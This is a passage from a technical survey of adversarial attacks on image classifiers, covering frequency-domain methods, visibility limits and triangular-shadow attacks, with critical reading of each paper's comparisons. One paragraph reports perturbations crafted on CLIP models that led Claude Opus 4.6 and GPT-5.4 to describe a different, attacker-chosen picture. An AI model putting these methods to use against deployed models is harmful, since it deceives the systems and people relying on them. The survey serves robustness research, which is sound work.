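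Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an even simpler method, SimBA, which needs the model's confidence in each label. SimBA picks a random direction from a list of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, takes a step of 0.2 and checks the confidence in the correct label. It keeps the step if the confidence falls. Otherwise, it tries the opposite step, and if that also fails, it discards the direction permanently. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ kept steps of size $\varepsilon$ produce a perturbation with an L2 size of exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, so 100 kept steps of 0.2 produce one of size 2.

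In the pixel version, each direction is one colour of one pixel, and a step changes that value by about 51 of 255 brightness levels. In SimBA-DCT, each direction is one low-frequency pattern, and a step changes every pixel, but typically by less than a quarter of a level. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, stepping either forwards or backwards lowered the model's confidence for 98% of the low-frequency directions, compared with 73% of the pixel directions.

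The table gives the median number of queries in both papers.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Full pixel space | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Any wrong label | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES | A chosen wrong label | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| SimBA | Any wrong label | 944 | 582 |
| SimBA | A chosen wrong label | 7,038 | 4,854 |

Only part of the boundary attack's reduction in queries comes from using low frequencies. The original version makes two queries per step and the low-frequency version makes one, so measured in steps, the median fell from about 2,010 to 1,128. This factor of 1.8 is close to the reduction for NES and SimBA.

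When the attacks had to produce a chosen label, SimBA-DCT did worse than SimBA by measures other than the median number of queries. It succeeded on 96.5% of images, while SimBA succeeded on all of them. It also averaged 8,824 queries against SimBA's 7,899, because a few images took a great many. Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest that the best range of frequencies differs from image to image. The low-frequency boundary attack already allowed for this by trying several cutoffs on each image and dropping the least successful.

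On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, with SimBA-DCT needing a median of 312 queries to reach a chosen label, compared with 297 for SimBA. A 32 × 32 image has few coefficients, and Maiya and colleagues later found that ordinary CIFAR-10 models are not especially sensitive to low frequencies.

Low-frequency perturbations also got past two simple defences. Guo, Frank and Weinberger put JPEG compression, or a reduction to 3 bits per colour, in front of the ResNet-50. The ordinary boundary attack then made no progress, but the low-frequency version reduced the mean squared change to about 0.001 (a typical pixel change of 8 levels) within 30,000 queries, without information about which defence was in place. Both defences mostly erase fine detail, so they erased the ordinary attack's small trial steps before the image reached the model.

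The information available to the attacker may matter more than the choice of frequencies. In 2019, Guo, Gardner and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, an online labelling service that returned confidence scores. With 5,000 queries per image, SimBA, which uses the scores, removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 photographs. The low-frequency boundary attack, which does not use the scores, did so for 25%. These results describe the service as it was then, but SimBA remains in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline.

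### Low, middle, high and random masks

Using fewer coefficients makes the search smaller, which alone might explain the savings, regardless of frequency. Sharma and colleagues tested this with masks that all kept the same number of coefficients but took them from the low, middle or high frequencies, or at random. They attacked with the momentum iterative method, which is related to PGD but carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. The 1,000 test images came from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The L∞ limit was 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker needed a specific label.

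The undefended target was NASNet-Large, a convolutional network. The main defended target was an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues also added the preprocessing step from each of the competition's top four defences to this network. The steps were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, geometric changes (shear, shift, zoom and rotation), and median smoothing. None of these ImageNet defences included PGD training.

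The transfer experiments used perturbations made on one or three other networks, either all undefended or all adversarially trained. The table compares the attack with a low-frequency mask to an attack without a mask.

| Where the attacker made the perturbation | Target | Effect of the low-frequency mask |
|---|---|---|
| On the target | Undefended | Lower success |
| On the target | Ensemble-trained | Higher success with one step or a chosen label, but no gain with ten steps and any wrong label |
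| On the ensemble-trained network | Same network with preprocessing | Much higher success |
| On other undefended networks | Undefended | No gain |
| On other networks, any wrong label | Defended | Much higher success |
| On other networks, a chosen label | Defended | No useful gain, as the attack fails with or without the mask |

The low-frequency mask beat the middle, high and random masks throughout, so the smaller search space can't fully explain its success. It gave no advantage against the undefended network, so low frequencies aren't a general weak point. The attack with no mask did much worse on defended networks than on the undefended one, while the low-frequency attack did about equally well on both. Low-frequency perturbations made on the ensemble-trained network fooled it as often with the trained denoiser, the competition's winning defence, as without.

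Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defended ImageNet models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The difference almost disappeared when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. Defended models were still somewhat less vulnerable to perturbations from undefended networks, but their advantage was smaller than it was against perturbations with no mask.

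They suggest this may be because it is inherently hard to make a network robust at low frequencies, or because the training included few low-frequency perturbations. Later evidence favours the second explanation, since the models that Maiya and colleagues trained on low-frequency perturbations learned to resist them.

#### The PGD-trained model

Sharma and colleagues tested PGD training only on CIFAR-10, using a network from Mądry and colleagues and a budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates in per cent for ten-step attacks in which any wrong label counts as a success.

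| Coefficients kept | Share of all coefficients | White-box | Transfer from another adversarially trained network | Transfer from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 54.6 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 37.0 | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

Here the mask only weakened the attack. Without any attack, the network misclassified 12.9% of the images. The full white-box attack raised this error rate by 41.7 percentage points, and the attack limited to 6.3% of the coefficients raised it by 24.1. The masked attack therefore still had more than half the effect of the full one, which fits the finding of Yin and colleagues that perturbations against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are mostly low-frequency. Perturbations generated with an ordinary network raised the error rate by at most 1.5 points, with or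 without a mask.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the contrast with ImageNet to image size, because a 32 × 32 picture doesn't have a wide range of frequencies to exploit. Their experiment can't confirm this because it changed both the dataset and the training method, from ensemble to PGD training. Maiya and colleagues later found that adversarial training on ImageNet improved robustness across the frequency spectrum. This suggests that the training method explains at least part of the contrast, and that the 2019 result should not be extended to PGD-trained ImageNet models.

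#### Visibility at 16/255

Sharma and colleagues point out another limit of the ImageNet comparison. At 16/255, perturbations made with their masks of 128 × 128 or smaller are visible, although the subject of the picture stays clear. They describe perturbations made without a mask as imperceptible at the same budget, and even at 32/255. They base both judgements on example images and did not test viewers.

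An equal L∞ budget therefore doesn't make the two attacks equally visible. To stay unnoticed, the low-frequency attack needs a smaller budget, which may reduce its advantage against defended models. Sharma and colleagues did not measure by how much. They take the result as evidence against L∞ as a measure of visibility, and later attacks use limits fitted to what a viewer can see in each image instead of a single cap.

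### Random spectra in place of many models

*Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes spectrum simulation, a method that randomly alters the image's spectrum while the attacker computes gradients, so that one substitute model can stand in for several. The method does not limit the perturbation's frequencies.

A perturbation made against one model tends to depend on that model's peculiarities, so it fails on others. Attacking many models at once reduces the problem, but collecting or training them is expensive. Long and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each DCT coefficient of the image, which shows how strongly a model responds to each frequency. The maps differed markedly between models. They reasoned that randomly changing such a map would have much the same effect as switching models.

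At each step of the attack, they make 20 altered copies of the current image $x$:

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=D^{-1}\left(D(x+\xi)\odot M\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 16 brightness levels, and $M$ now multiplies each coefficient by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of by one or zero. The earlier row 10, 10, 20, 20 has coefficients 30, −9.24, 0 and 3.83. Without the noise, factors of 0.8, 1.2, 1 and 0.5 turn the row into 5.3, 7.7, 16.3 and 18.7. It is darker and less sharp, but still has a dark half followed by a bright half.

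By the chain rule, the factor that scales a coefficient also scales the gradient for that coefficient. Each copy therefore acts like a model with somewhat different sensitivity to each frequency. The attack averages the 20 gradients, takes an ordinary sign step and repeats this ten times within an L∞ bound of 16/255.

Long and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tried them on five other ordinary networks. The momentum iterative method alone had an average success rate of 45.4%. Adding spectrum simulation raised the rate to 83.9%, compared with 78.3% for the best rival momentum-based attack. Some of the gain over the plain method comes from averaging 20 gradients instead of using one, but variance tuning, a rival that also sampled 20 nearby images per step, reached only 67.5%.

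Long and colleagues also isolated the role of frequency by applying the same kind of random noise and scaling directly to the pixels, without the DCT. This lowered the success rate of images made on Inception v3 by 15 percentage points. Splitting the image into small blocks before the DCT, as JPEG does, also weakened the attack.

Their headline result is an average success rate of 95.4% against nine defences, for images made on four networks at once by combining spectrum simulation with momentum and three other ways of varying the input. A similar combination built on Admix, which blends in small amounts of other pictures, reached 89.8% in the same test. With Inception v3 as the only source, the spectrum simulation combination averaged 79.3%.

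The nine defences were three ensemble-trained networks, JPEG compression, a network that cleans the image, randomised smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies), and three defences from the 2017 competition. None was a PGD-trained network, so the 95.4%, like the ImageNet results of Sharma and colleagues, does not cover that kind of defence.

### The claimed gains in a 2026 benchmark

Researchers who propose a transfer attack usually choose which attacks to compare it with. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran more than a hundred attacks under common settings. They made most of the adversarial images on a ResNet-50. For attacks that accept any wrong label, they used ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They tested the images on the same ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and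 five defences.

The table shows some of their success rates, averaged by type of target. The last column includes the ResNet-50, which the attacker had full access to.

| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| Admix | 75.1 | 50.6 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
| DEM | 91.1 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
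| Spectrum simulation | 86.1 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 68.7 |
| FGSRA | 88.5 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 68.8 |
| MFI | 83.7 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 67.8 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

The results support the central claim of Long and colleagues. Without the ResNet-50, spectrum simulation doubles the average success rate of the momentum method, from 33.1% to 66.3%. The gain extends to vision transformers, which Long and colleagues had not tested. Spectrum simulation also clearly outperforms Admix.

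The claim that spectrum simulation outperformed other attacks was weaker from the start, because Long and colleagues left DEM out of their comparison. DEM, an older attack that averages gradients over copies of the image resized by different factors, comes within 0.6 points of spectrum simulation. By 2026 spectrum simulation ranked seventh among 19 attacks that transform the input, more than 20 points behind the top attack, OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations.

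Later frequency-based attacks have not clearly improved on it. FGSRA, which averages gradients from samples near the image in frequency space, has almost the same overall score. MFI adds high-frequency content from other pictures and does better against the defences but worse elsewhere. Two more, CMF and FAP, average 60.7% and 42.9%. Varying the spectrum is evidently a good way to stop a perturbation from fitting a single model too closely, but it has no special advantage over other methods. The rankings allow every attack the same number of steps, but some attacks use more computation because they calculate many more gradients at each step.

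The benchmark also includes an adversarially trained network, which spectrum simulation fooled on 46.0% of images. The plain iterative attack hardly transfers to most networks, but it fooled this one on 39.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues divide by all adversarial images, so both rates probably include many images that this network misclassifies even without an attack. Spectrum simulation's gain over the plain attack was much larger on the denoiser defence, where the rate rose from 5.9% to 72.9%.

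Researchers have also used frequency methods to attack models that describe images in words. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three open CLIP models to make perturbations with a budget of 16/255. These led Claude Opus 4.6 to describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, in 76.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 44.5%, with GPT-4o judging similarity. An older attack that includes spectrum simulation scored 0% on both models in a smaller test of 100 image pairs.

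## Experiments that fit the change to the image's own frequency content

An L∞ cap sets the same limit for every pixel, whatever the pattern, although a ripple that stands out in a clear sky disappears in gravel. From 2020 onwards, researchers tried to hide the change better, either by giving each frequency its own visibility limit or by altering only the frequencies that a picture already contains. Showing that this works requires comparing two attacks at the same visibility or the same success rate, but several of the published comparisons hold neither constant.

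### A visibility limit for each frequency

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person can detect. For a DCT coefficient, it is how far the coefficient must rise or fall before a viewer sees a difference. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, took the values from a model of human vision that engineers use in image compression. They divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, so that each block has 64 coefficients. For each pattern, the model gives the smallest detectable change in luminance, $T$:

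$$\log_{10} T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\left(\log_{10} f-\log_{10} f_{\min}\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree of the viewer's field of view. The eye is most sensitive at $f_{\min}$, about 5.4 cycles per degree for a screen of medium brightness, and the squared term raises the threshold on both sides of it. The first term makes diagonal patterns harder to see than horizontal or vertical ones, by a factor of up to 1.4. A second formula turns $T$ into a limit on the coefficient, for pixel values from 0 to 255:

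$$t=\frac{255\,T}{2\,c_1c_2\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ come from the DCT, and the bracketed term is the screen's luminance range, 175 candelas per square metre. The highest-frequency diagonal pattern in a block has 20.4 cycles per degree, which gives a $T$ of 11.8. Both constants are 1/2 for this pattern, so $t$ is 255 × 11.8 / 87.5, or 34.4.

Deng and Karam then doubled all the limits. The table shows four of the results and the largest pixel change each pattern can cause on its own.

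| Pattern in the 8 × 8 block | Limit on the coefficient | Largest pixel change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 34.6 | 4.3 |
| Most visible | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Middle diagonal | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| Fastest diagonal | 68.8 | 16.5 |

Because of the doubling, a single pattern changed by its full limit should already be visible according to the model, and a perturbation can change all 64 patterns at once. The limits also assume the viewer sits 60 cm from the screen. At 30 cm, every pattern has half as many cycles per degree, and the same formulas lower the limit for the fastest diagonal from 69 to about 13. Someone who leans in or enlarges the picture may therefore see a perturbation that was hidden at 60 cm.

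These limits are the same for every image, so they suit a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model when an attacker adds it to almost any picture. Deng and Karam computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 50,000 others. The baseline used the same search with an L∞ cap of 10 levels. The figures give the percentage of test pictures whose predicted label changed, whether or not it had been right before.

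| Network | L∞ cap of 10 | JND limits, middle frequencies | JND limits, middle and high | JND limits, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Inception v3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |

Perturbations made on ResNet-152 with middle and high frequencies also transferred better. On average, they changed the labels predicted by four other networks 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

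The comparison doesn't match the attacks on Lp size or measured visibility. If every coefficient reached its limit, the root-mean-square pixel change would be about 23.5 levels, while the baseline can't exceed 10. The real difference was probably smaller, because many high-frequency coefficients stayed well inside their limits. Deng and Karam judged from example pictures that the version with middle and high frequencies was nearly imperceptible, and that the version with all frequencies was about as visible as the baseline, with stronger texture in close-ups. If they are right about the first version, it is the better evidence for their method, because it looked fainter than the baseline and still fooled every network in the table more often.

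They also tested the perturbations on three networks with a defence that was designed against universal attacks and repairs distorted features inside the network. The JND version using all frequencies lowered the accuracy of the defended VGG16 from 66.3% to 51.1%, while the baseline lowered it to 62.5%. On the defended GoogLeNet, the JND version lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 58.4%, and the baseline lowered it to 65.5%. Both attacks lowered the accuracy of the defended ResNet-152 by less than 5 percentage points. These results don't show how well the attacks work on adversarially trained models.

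### Limits that follow the image

A strong pattern in a picture hides changes to similar patterns, an effect called contrast masking. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) used a just-noticeable-difference (JND) model that includes this effect. The model limits the change to each frequency coefficient to a base value, set by the eye's sensitivity to that frequency, multiplied by a masking factor computed from the block's own coefficients. A block of gravel can therefore be changed more than a block of sky.

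Wang, Feng and colleagues' attack computes the gradient of the loss on a substitute model, an ordinary Inception v3, and transforms it with the DCT. It then multiplies each component by the JND, adds a fraction of the result to the image's coefficients and repeats the process up to ten times. They tested the altered images on three other ordinary networks and on three Inception v3 models trained on attacked images, two of them by ensemble adversarial training. All six had classified the 1,000 original images correctly, so the success rates don't include images the networks already misclassified.

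They first adjusted the strength of the JND attacks until the average success rate roughly matched that of the baseline, which had an L∞ cap of 14 levels. The table gives success rates in per cent alongside FSIMc, a computed score of similarity to the original that is 1 for an identical image.

| Attack | Three ordinary networks | Three networks trained on attacked images | All six | FSIMc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
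| One gradient step | 33.5 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 0.762 |
| The same with frequency JND | 28.4 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 0.915 |
| Momentum | 49.2 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 0.815 |
| The same with frequency JND | 42.3 | 36.7 | 39.5 | 0.928 |
| Momentum with varied inputs | 66.9 | 32.1 | 49.5 | 0.816 |
| The same with frequency JND | 55.2 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 0.921 |

With the same average success rate, the JND versions produced images much closer to the originals, and ten volunteers also rated these images as less distorted. But the JND versions succeeded less often on ordinary networks and more often on the other three, so an attacker who faces only ordinary networks would give up some success for the better image.

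Wang, Feng and colleagues then reversed the test, weakening each baseline until its FSIMc matched that of the JND version. At equal FSIMc, the JND version succeeded 10.1 to 13.1 percentage points more often. This test is fairer than most in this literature, but it depends on how well FSIMc measures what people see.

Some of the gain may come from the frequency attack's use of the size of each gradient value, since the baselines use only the sign. A second version, which applied JND limits to pixels and kept the sign step, gained only 1.9 to 4.5 points at equal quality. Neither version kept the changes below the JND. The pixel version allowed more than twice the estimated threshold, and the frequency version had no fixed cap, so the JND controlled where the change went and a separate setting controlled its size.

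A simpler way to protect the visible part of a picture is to penalise any change to its low frequencies. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo et al., 2022) does this with a discrete wavelet transform, according to *DASH* (2025), a paper on combining attacks. The attack makes the network's internal description of the altered image differ from that of the original.

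The simplest wavelet transform replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and their difference. For the row 10, 10, 20, 20, the averages are 10 and 20. Changing the pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4 leaves both averages unchanged and incurs no penalty, whereas raising every pixel by 4 shifts both averages and is penalised. The attack can therefore add fine texture with little penalty, but is penalised for adding blotches or shifting brightness. The drawback for the attacker is that blurring or JPEG compression removes fine texture more easily than slow variation.

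### Removing detail and rescaling frequencies

Attacks can also change an image's frequency coefficients directly instead of adding a separate perturbation. In 2021, Duan and colleagues introduced AdvDrop, an attack that drops information from an image. It resembles JPEG compression, which divides each DCT coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies it by the step size again. JPEG uses preset step sizes, while AdvDrop searches for ones that make the model misclassify the image. *DASH* describes AdvDrop as dropping high-frequency components that people can't perceive.

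*Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) proposed MUFIA, a "multiplicative filter attack" that instead multiplies each coefficient by a learned factor. The four-pixel row shows the difference.

| | Flat | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coefficients | 30 | −9.24 | 0 | 3.83 |
| Rounded to multiples of 8 | 32 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
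| Change from rounding | 2 | 1.24 | 0 | −3.83 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 24 | −7.39 | 0 | 3.06 |
| Change from multiplying | −6 | 1.85 | 0 | −0.77 |

Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half a step, but it erases any coefficient smaller than that. In this row, 73% of the energy of the change is in the fast pattern, which disappears. Multiplying a coefficient $V$ by a factor $q$ gives

$$V'-V=qV-V=(q-1)V$$

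If $V$ is 0, the change is 0 whatever the factor, so the attack cannot add a missing frequency. Coefficients with the same factor change in proportion to their size. Here 90% of the energy of the change is in the flat pattern, and the whole row becomes darker. A multiplicative attack with equal factors therefore produces a change with the same spectrum as the image. Unequal factors can shift the change towards weak frequencies, but changing a weak coefficient by a large amount requires an extreme factor.

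MUFIA changes only an image's brightness channel, which avoids strange colours. It divides the channel into blocks and applies the same grid of factors to each. All the factors start at 1, which leaves the image unaltered, and the attack then adjusts them over 100 steps to minimise

$$\max\left(\cos(f(\hat{x}),c)+\kappa,\,0\right)+\lambda\left(1-\cos(D(\hat{x}),D(x))\right)$$

The first term falls as the model's output $f(\hat{x})$ moves away from the correct label $c$. The second term, a penalty, grows as the DCT coefficients of the altered image $\hat{x}$ diverge from those of the original. The constant $\kappa$ sets the margin, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the cosine ignores length, multiplying every coefficient by the same positive factor leaves it at 1. Uniformly darkening a grey picture therefore incurs no penalty.

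Machiraju and colleagues tested models built to resist common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. PRIME and AugMix train on randomly transformed pictures, Card combines several heavily pruned networks, and DeiT-B is a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. LPIPS is a computed distance between pictures, so lower values mean more similar pictures.

| Dataset | Model | Clean images | Common corruptions | MUFIA | LPIPS under MUFIA |
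|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.3 | 73.5 | 0 | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-10 | PRIME | 93.1 | 89.1 | 2.3 | 0.163 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 95.8 | 89.1 | 0 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-10 | Card | 96.6 | 92.8 | 38.7 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet | PRIME | 75.3 | 56.4 | 0.5 | 0.224 |
| ImageNet | AugMix | 77.3 | 49.3 | 0.4 | 0.243 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B | 81.4 | 67.6 | 6.7 | 0.221 |

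Card was again the most resistant model on CIFAR-100, where it kept 13.3% accuracy while the other three fell below 1%. Machiraju and colleagues take Card's results as a sign of real resilience. The search may also have failed, since a different loss or more starting points might have found damaging factors.

Machiraju and colleagues conclude that training against known corruptions doesn't prepare a model for new ones, but this is broader than their figures support. The corruption test applies the same fixed damage for every model, while MUFIA uses the model's gradients to fit the damage to each picture. Much of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the optimisation, as it does for other white-box attacks. Nobody has shown that weather or a poor camera would produce the same combinations of factors. None of the models had adversarial training, so the results don't show how well MUFIA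 would work against that defence.

The experiment also didn't compare MUFIA with another attack at equal visibility or equal Lp size. Machiraju and colleagues compare MUFIA's LPIPS with that of common corruptions, which averages about 0.13 and reaches about 0.45. All four ImageNet values are well above that average but within the range for common corruptions. In a separate test with a smaller grid of factors and fewer steps, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 model rose steadily as the similarity penalty increased. The near-zero accuracies therefore depend on how much visible change the attacker accepts.

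For most CIFAR models, MUFIA's learned factors changed high frequencies much more than low ones, but for every ImageNet model MUFIA also had to reduce low frequencies. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues' earlier finding that ordinary ImageNet models depend mainly on low frequencies.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) described an entry that applied a map of weights to an image's Fourier coefficients. The entry's designers wanted the change to fall mostly at high frequencies, where they expected people to notice it least. The paper came out before Machiraju and colleagues presented what they believed was the first multiplicative filter attack on images.

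### Noise with the same spectrum as the image

Yoshida and Okuda, of Doshisha University in Japan, returned to added noise in a paper published in December 2025. Their method is called "input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation" (IFAP). According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), it makes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then reshapes it in the DCT domain to fit an envelope computed from the picture's own spectrum. The perturbation's strength at each frequency therefore follows the picture's. Earlier methods with a fixed mask would use the same frequency band for every picture.

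This method relies on masking, meaning that people are less sensitive to a change that resembles what is already in the picture. It leads to nearly the opposite choice from that of Luo and colleagues, whose wavelet penalty relies on people being less sensitive to very fine patterns. An envelope that follows a natural picture puts much of the noise at low frequencies, where the wavelet penalty discourages it. A method that considers only one of these effects may hide the change poorly in some pictures, which is a reason to combine them, as Wang, Feng and colleagues did.

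Doshisha University reports that IFAP fooled a wide range of networks and that its altered images resembled the originals more closely than those from existing attacks did. One of the measures was a new score, Freq_Cossim, which compares the spectrum of the noise with that of the original image. Because IFAP shapes the noise to match that spectrum, a high score shows that the method worked as intended, but not that a person would notice the noise less.

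IFAP's noise reportedly survived JPEG compression and blurring better than that of other methods, which is plausible for noise that is mostly at low frequencies. But both defences are image-cleaning steps, and the university reports no test on adversarially trained models. It also doesn't specify whether the competing attacks had equal Lp budgets or equal visibility.

### The structure-aware attack of September 2026

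Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, did test adversarially trained models. They replaced the DCT with a Gabor frame, a collection of short waves that each occupy only part of the picture. The collection has more waves than there are pixels, so the waves overlap, and it can describe an edge or a patch of texture more directly than waves that cross the whole picture. Their attack limits the perturbation $\delta$ by

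$$\delta^{T}M\delta\le\varepsilon^2$$

The matrix $M$ measures how much of each Gabor wave the perturbation contains and gives less weight to waves that overlap heavily with others. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, and a modified form of PGD searches inside it. The matrix depends on the chosen waves and the image size but not on the image's content, so this attack is "structure-aware" in a weaker sense than IFAP or the JND attack with masking.

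Kouni and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, and with the Fourier-limited PGD of Zhang and colleagues. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and some combined adversarial training with other defences. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, when an image made on one model was tried on another from the same group. The budget is the L∞ limit for AutoAttack and the Fourier-limited PGD.

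| Models | Budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 4/255 | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

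The Gabor attack succeeded about twice as often as the other attacks on the defended ImageNet models at the smaller budget. Kouni and colleagues chose the size of the ellipsoid so that its volume equalled that of the L∞ box. The result would be important if they had instead made the attacks equally visible or equally large.

Regions of equal volume can allow changes of very different sizes. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 has the same area as an ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.1. An attacker can make a change ten times as large by moving along the ellipse's length, and the Gabor attack's update rule favours the long directions. Even a sphere does not limit each pixel separately, as the L∞ box does. For one colour channel of 224 × 224 pixels at 4/255, a sphere with the same volume as this box has a radius of about 434 brightness levels. Within that radius, an attacker could change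 every pixel by about 1.9 levels or turn one pixel from black to white.

The table suggests that the budgets aren't comparable across attacks. Doubling the budget raised the success of AutoAttack and Fourier PGD on defended ImageNet models by about 8 to 11 points, but left the Gabor attack almost unchanged, at 63.4% and 63.5%. Either the Gabor perturbations were already large enough at the smaller budget to be nearly as effective as they could be, or the search stopped before it reached the limit. In both cases, the nominal budget is a poor measure of the attack's strength at a given perturbation size.

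AutoAttack is also a weak baseline in this test, because its designers built it to attack a model directly, not to transfer from one model to another. Kouni and colleagues did not include spectrum simulation or the stronger transfer attacks that followed it. All three success rates may include images that the target misclassified before the attack.

To show how visible the changes are, Kouni and colleagues give structural similarity scores for a few example pictures, on which their attack scored slightly better than the other two. A stronger test would shrink the ellipsoid until the attack's average score over the whole test set equalled that of a rival attack, then compare success rates. Wang, Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2020 using FSIMc.

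## Experiments with simulated shadows

A shadow attack can change an image in far fewer ways than a frequency attack. In the version Zhong and colleagues published in 2022, the attacker chooses only the three corners of a triangular shadow, which takes six numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a pixel attack on an ImageNet photograph.

### The shadow model

Zhong and colleagues assume that a shadow changes how light a surface looks and leaves its colour alone. RGB values mix lightness and colour, so they first convert the image to LAB, a colour code that keeps them apart. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, while A runs from green to red and B from blue to yellow. Inside the triangle, they multiply L by the shadow coefficient k:

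$$(L,\,A,\,B)\;\rightarrow\;(kL,\,A,\,B)$$

A mask marks the pixels that belong to the sign, so the parts of the triangle that stick out over the background have no effect. The last step converts the image back to RGB.

When k is 0.43, a pixel's lightness drops from 70 to 30.1. Lightness follows perceived brightness, which falls more slowly than physical light, so the shaded pixel represents a surface that reflects about 15% as much light as before.

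The value 0.43 came from 400 photographs in the public SBU Shadow dataset. In the same photographs, the mean ratios of channel values in shaded areas to those in lit areas were 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B, with standard deviations of only 0.05 and 0.07. Zhong and colleagues took this as support for changing lightness alone. LAB also did better than the two other colour spaces they tried.

The ratio of 0.90 for B may still correspond to a visible tint. Zhong and colleagues discarded signs with an average lightness below 120, so they evidently used the version of LAB that stores each channel as a number from 0 to 255. In that version, neutral grey has a B value of 128, and a ratio of 0.90 moves it about 13 levels towards blue. Outdoor shadows are often bluish because the sky still lights them, but the simulated ones lack this tint.

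The ratio for lightness also varied widely between photographs, so Zhong and colleagues ran the attack with values of k from 0.20 (a very dark shadow) to 0.70 (a faint one).

### Searching for the triangle without gradients

The attacker uses only the classifier's confidence scores and tries to place the triangle so that confidence in the true label drops below that of another label.

Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from queries by moving the triangle's corners slightly and recording how the confidence changed. The estimates either vanished or exploded. The researchers suspected this happened because the corners can take only discrete positions and because each pixel is either inside or outside the triangle.

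A tiny shift of one corner of the shadow triangle usually doesn't change which pixels the triangle covers, so the confidence stays the same and the estimated slope is zero. If the shift does cover a new pixel, that pixel darkens at once. In a made-up example, a shift of 0.001 pixels drops one pixel's lightness from 70 to 30.1, and the confidence falls by 0.02. The estimated slope is then −20 per pixel, which is useless as a guide because a confidence can't fall by more than 1.

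They turned instead to particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds looking for food. Each "particle" is one candidate triangle, with a position $x$ (its six coordinates) and a velocity $v$. After each round of queries, the particle moves partly towards the best triangle it has found itself, $p$, and partly towards the best that any particle has found, $g$. In the usual form of the method, the update is

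$$v \leftarrow wv + c_1r_1(p-x) + c_2r_2(g-x), \qquad x \leftarrow x+v$$

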